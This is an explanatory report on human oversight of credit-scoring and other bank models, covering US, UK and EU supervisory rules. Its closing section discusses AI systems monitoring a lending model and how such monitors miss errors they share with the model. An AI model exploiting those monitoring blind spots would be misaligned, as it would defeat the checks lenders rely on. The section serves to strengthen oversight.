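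Experiments outside finance show that adding a second reviewer can contribute little. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews two aviation studies in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In a simulated chemical plant, people in pairs reduced their checks so much that the two together checked about as much as one person.

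Cymek's own experiments were more encouraging. In each, about 60 people searched blurred images for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair. In one experiment, inspectors couldn't see each other's results. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than expected from two people working independently. In the other, the second inspectors saw marks they thought their partner had made. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, but pairs still found 67% of the targets in the final block, when the marks had stopped appearing.

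So hiding the first decision may not greatly increase the number of errors that two people catch. But the participants were looking for letters in an hour-long experiment, and loan reviewers who have worked together for years may relax more than they did. The better reason for a lender to hide the first decision is that a second reviewer who has seen it can't provide an independent estimate of how often the first reviewer is wrong.

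Independent reviewers can still miss the same error if they all use the same information. Three careful reviewers will approve the same bad loan if the income in the file is false and none of them has a payslip. Each layer of review should therefore check something different. The loan officer can read original documents, the monitoring team can follow repayments and the validator can test the code. The lender can test whether these checks differ by sending a planted error through the whole process and recording who missed it and who caught it.

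## What do supervisors ask for, and do they still count on human reviewers?

Supervisors still count on people to check models, but they differ in how much they specify. American agencies now leave most of the details to each bank, and UK regulators concentrate on which senior manager is responsible. EU law is the most detailed about what a person overseeing a credit-scoring system must be able to do, although its duties have been slow to take effect. None of these regimes requires a lender to measure how many of a model's errors its reviewers catch.

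### What did American supervisors change in 2026?

For 15 years American banks followed guidance on model risk management called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state banks, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). This table compares the new guidance with the original text from the OCC (2011).

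| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and practical limits |
| Models that predict far ahead | "Early warning" measures from soon after launch, as well as a full backtest | No equivalent passage |
| Overrides | Record the reasons, track the results, and treat frequent or successful overrides as a likely sign that the model needs revision | No equivalent passage |
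| Independent challenge | By people with the right incentives, competence and influence | By people with expertise, independence and standing |
| Power to restrict a model | Control staff should have it | Limits on use are an option, but the text doesn't say who can impose them |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| A bank that doesn't follow it | Supervisors treated the guidance as an expectation | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

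The early-warning passage suited consumer lending, where a full backtest takes more than a year. Banks could follow it by comparing early missed payments across cohorts. They can still do this under SR 26-2, which retains ongoing monitoring, but examiners no longer have a passage to cite when asking for it.

The override passage was only a rule of thumb, but a bank that followed it had to find out whether its overrides were right.

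A bank could satisfy the annual review simply by confirming that its earlier validation was still good enough. In 2025, the OCC told small banks that the old guidance did not require them to validate models every year, so the loosening began before April 2026.

The agencies also cut several warnings about over-dependence. The 2011 text cautioned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that favor them, and may think the model is safe merely because its results have been good. It said validation matters in calm periods, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. It also described a credit model that doesn't reflect a change in lending practices and leads to costly decisions before its performance visibly falls, which is close to what Rajan and colleagues think happened with subprime mortgages. SR 26-2 still encourages feedback from a model's users but doesn't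 warn that it may be one-sided.

SR 26-2 also defines a model more narrowly. It covers "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic, such as calculations in spreadsheets, while the 2011 text singled out spreadsheets as particularly risky. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still count because it applies statistical theory. But a bank might now argue that the spreadsheet step JPMorgan got wrong, dividing a change by the average of two rates, is only arithmetic.

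Fewer banks are likely to follow the new guidance, SR 26-2, than followed the old. When the FDIC adopted the earlier guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, it left out most of its banks with less than $1 billion in assets. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion, though smaller banks with many complex models may also find it relevant.

Despite the promise of no supervisory criticism, a footnote lets supervisors act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. Supervisors therefore won't criticize a bank just for skipping an annual review, but they can act if the neglected model puts the bank in danger. As a result, they will probably step in later, when there is more damage to cite.

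### Why did the agencies change it, and what do critics say?

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the agencies drew on 15 years of supervision, feedback from banks and advances in modeling, and wanted each bank to match its effort to its own risks. Suitable practices may vary from bank to bank.

This is a reasonable argument about how to use scarce validators. Suppose a bank has 200 models and 8,000 hours a year to review them. If it splits the hours equally, each model gets 40. If 20 of the models carry most of the risk, the bank could give each of those 200 hours and each of the others about 22. But the bank has to judge correctly which 20 matter, and it may use its new freedom to cut the 8,000 hours instead of shifting them to the riskier models.

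The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They promised to ask "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI. The American Bankers Association welcomed this plan in its ABA Banking Journal (2026).

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, agrees that the old framework was a poor fit for large language models but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. It warns banks that examiners will still ask how they test and challenge their AI. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though it was labeled guidance. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, similarly argues that banks still have to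 face these risks. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for checking that such systems operate safely.

These critics focus on AI agents. SR 26-2 still covers lenders' credit scorecards, and for those the missing passages on overrides and early warnings may matter more. The exception for unsafe practices also depends on supervisors' willingness to use it. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the agencies to scrap separate recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize a bank.

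### What guidance has followed?

By June 2026, examiners were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, without waiting for new rules (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). That same month, a group of state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies that had left agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

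The most detailed federal document is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework dated 4 November for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, among other uses, but the OCC intends it mainly for generative and agentic systems.

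The framework distinguishes two human roles, which Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes:

- A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank acts on it.
- A human on the loop watches the system and has the authority and "practical ability" to intervene.

A bank can choose between them according to how serious a mistake would be, whether the bank could reverse it, how independently the system acts and how many decisions it makes. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

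"Practical ability" requires more than a stop button, which is of little use to a lender without a fallback. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

But the framework creates no new expectations for banks. It lists what examiners may consider, and most of its suggestions use words such as "may" and "could". Oddly, it also gives examiners more detailed questions about human review for an AI agent that helps with loan applications than for an older scorecard that rejects thousands of them.

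### What do UK regulators ask for?

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has five principles on model risk, in force since May 2024. They apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Such a bank should:

1. list its models and rank them by risk
2. make a senior manager responsible for the overall framework
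3. develop and use models soundly
4. have people independent of the developers validate them
5. have ways to limit the harm when a model performs badly, including restrictions on its use.

The principles set more requirements for the validator than for the loan officer. A validator must be independent and able to challenge developers. The bank decides how many files a loan officer handles, whether the officer sees the model's output first, and whether anyone tests the officer's attention.

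The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers, has no rules specific to AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, existing rules apply instead. They include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for ordinary customers, and a regime that holds named senior managers responsible for their part of the business.

Firms found it hard to see how these general rules applied to AI. On 19 October 2026 the FCA responded with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working through a failure). LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, advises firms to compare each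 of their uses of AI with the examples and expect closer scrutiny.

The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. The warning is apt because UK firms now get many of their most important AI systems from outside suppliers.

*AI in asset management*, by the accounting firm Buzzacott, interprets the FCA as wanting investment managers to have procedures for overriding AI and evidence that people can understand and challenge its outputs. A lender could meet the second expectation with training attendance records, but the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch would be much better evidence.

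David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues that the October examples shed little light on what the FCA expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). This is a serious problem for a regime that relies on personal responsibility. Senior managers can defend a failure by showing that they took reasonable steps to prevent it, so managers and regulators need a similar idea of which steps are reasonable. The FCA has since published further expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

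UK data protection law separately requires lenders to give people meaningful information about automated decisions that significantly affect them, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for firms to take these decisions without human involvement, but customers can still give their side, ask for a person to intervene and contest the decision.

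### What does the EU's AI Act require?

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness and those that price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover lending to companies, and the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

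- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the lender must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could be the most useful of these if it includes enough time for each file.

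The Act requires that people be able to override a credit-scoring system, but it doesn't require a person to approve each loan. It also sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers should catch, so it leaves open whether an override that nobody ever uses is enough.

These duties, including those in Article 14, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

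The EU's data protection law has given loan applicants some protection since 2018. Someone refused a loan by a purely automated process can explain their circumstances, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. After the Schufa ruling, a lender may not be able to get around these rights by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

### Does accountability matter more than a person in the loop?

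In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, questioned how much a human in the loop achieves. They suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). The opposing view, which is closer to Article 14, is that a person must be able to stop or change an individual decision.

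Speed is the simplest argument for putting the whole system first. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. If losses had built up evenly, the firm would have lost about $51 million in the five minutes a supervisor might have needed to notice the problem, understand it and stop the system. Nobody could have approved the more than 4 million trades one by one. Human judgment would have been more useful earlier, when someone could have set an automatic limit and tested the software.

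Consumer lending is slower, but volume causes a similar problem. If a model decides 8,000 applications a month, having a person approve each one in two minutes would take 267 hours, and two minutes is barely enough to compare an income figure with a payslip. A monitoring team that spent those hours tracking early missed payments and carefully reviewing a sample of files would have a much better chance of noticing a general rise in risk.

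Individual review can also move blame to the wrong person. If a loan officer signs every approval, a manager can say after a failure that a human checked each loan, even though the manager chose the model and set the caseload. A manager who is responsible for the whole system has a reason to find out whether the checks work. The evidence on overrides also weighs against relying on individual review, since reviewers with no extra information often failed to improve on the model's decisions and sometimes made them worse.

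One reason to review decisions individually is that some applicants have unusual circumstances. Suppose a nurse returns to Britain after six years abroad with an almost empty credit file. The model gives her a 9% chance of default, and the lender declines her. That estimate may be right for applicants with empty files as a group, but she has a permanent hospital job and a long record of repaying loans in Canada, so her own risk is much lower. If so, no measure of the whole system would reveal the error. Only someone who learns about her job and the Canadian loans can correct the decision.

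Being heard also has value apart from accuracy. A lender may refuse an applicant because a credit bureau put someone else's debt in their file, and the applicant is the person most likely to know. Fining a senior manager two years later does not help someone who lost a home purchase the week they were refused. In *FCA Approach to AI*, the law firm Herrington Carmichael interprets the FCA's approach as requiring both explainable decisions and a way to contest them.

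Accountability at the top also depends on who the senior managers are. At AXA Rosenberg, the person with the most power over the model hid its error. Giving several people the power to stop a system protects a firm against a senior manager who would prefer to wait.

Each side is right about different decisions. The table compares some common ones by how much time the firm has and whether it can undo them.

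| Decision | Time available | Can the firm undo it? | Most useful human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an ordinary consumer loan | Hours or days | Not easily, once the borrower has the money | Monitor groups of loans and check a sample of files |
| Refusing an ordinary consumer loan | Hours or days | Yes, if the applicant still wants the loan | Review the case if the applicant asks |
| Approving a large business loan | Days or weeks | Not easily | Decide before any money goes out |
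| Blocking a card payment as possible fraud | Seconds | Usually within minutes | Answer quickly when the customer calls |
| Placing an automated trade | Less than a second | Rarely | Set limits in advance and be ready to stop the system |

Reviewing decisions on request takes far less staff time than reviewing all of them. Suppose 3,000 of the 8,000 automatic decisions each month are refusals, and 5% of the refused applicants ask for human review. At 30 minutes each, those 150 reviews would take 75 hours a month. Reviewing all 8,000 files for 15 minutes each would take 2,000 hours.

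But appeals reveal only some of a model's errors, because applicants have a reason to contest a wrongful rejection but not a wrongful approval. If a model starts to underestimate risk, most of its new errors will be bad approvals, and the number of appeals may even fall. People also appeal less when they don't know their rights or expect to lose. A lender therefore needs both review on request, to treat applicants fairly, and close monitoring, to protect itself from losses.

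A lender that follows the officials' advice should be able to say what warning signs its accountable manager would see if the model began to fail, and how soon. Without those signs, the manager is responsible for a problem they can't see until losses occur. Putting individual review first has a similar weakness if nobody checks whether the reviewers still disagree with the model for good reasons.

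### Could other AI systems do the monitoring?

If human reviewers are too slow or too few, another AI system could check the model's decisions. It could read all 8,000 files and compare each stated income with the payslip without fatigue. Staff would then review only the files it flags.

Suppose the model makes 160 errors in the 8,000 decisions, and the AI monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the correct decisions. It flags 144 errors and 78 correct decisions. Staff can review these 222 files in about 56 hours, at 15 minutes each. Only 16 errors get through, a result few teams of people could match.

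The main objection is that the monitor may make the same mistakes as the model. Suppose 48 of the 160 errors come from false incomes in a data feed that both systems use, and the monitor misses all 48. Adding more monitors of the same kind would hardly help catch them.

| AI monitors | Errors that get through if their mistakes are independent | Errors that get through if 48 errors have a shared cause |
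|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 59 |
| 2 | 2 | 49 |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 | 48 |

The lender might not notice the difference. With the shared cause, one monitor flags 179 files instead of 222, so a monthly report would show fewer problems and less work for staff. If the lender checked 200 of the unflagged files, it should expect about 1.5 errors with the shared cause and 0.4 without it, too few errors to tell the two cases apart.

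Research on language models suggests that shared mistakes are common, although it did not test lending. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Buying the monitor from a different supplier may therefore provide less independence than a lender expects.

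Long before AI monitors existed, supervisors advised banks in the 2011 guidance to compare a model with an alternative, but warned that close agreement could give "a false degree of comfort". SR 26-2 drops that warning, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies still tell banks to consider the combined risk when several models rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. That advice also fits a model and its monitor, although SR 26-2 does not cover monitors built on generative AI.

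A lender can make the monitor more independent by giving it different evidence from the model's. If the model uses incomes from a data feed, the monitor could use bank statements or payslips that the lender obtains separately. The lender can also plant different kinds of errors and see which the monitor misses. Planting twenty files with false incomes from the shared feed would expose the fault in the example, because a monitor that caught 90% of such errors would almost never miss all twenty.

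Staff who see only the files an AI monitor flags may stop looking for other problems, so they need a regular sample of unflagged files, including some with planted errors. The monitoring team should also keep comparing predictions with early missed payments, because whether a borrower pays doesn't depend on what the model or the monitor predicted.
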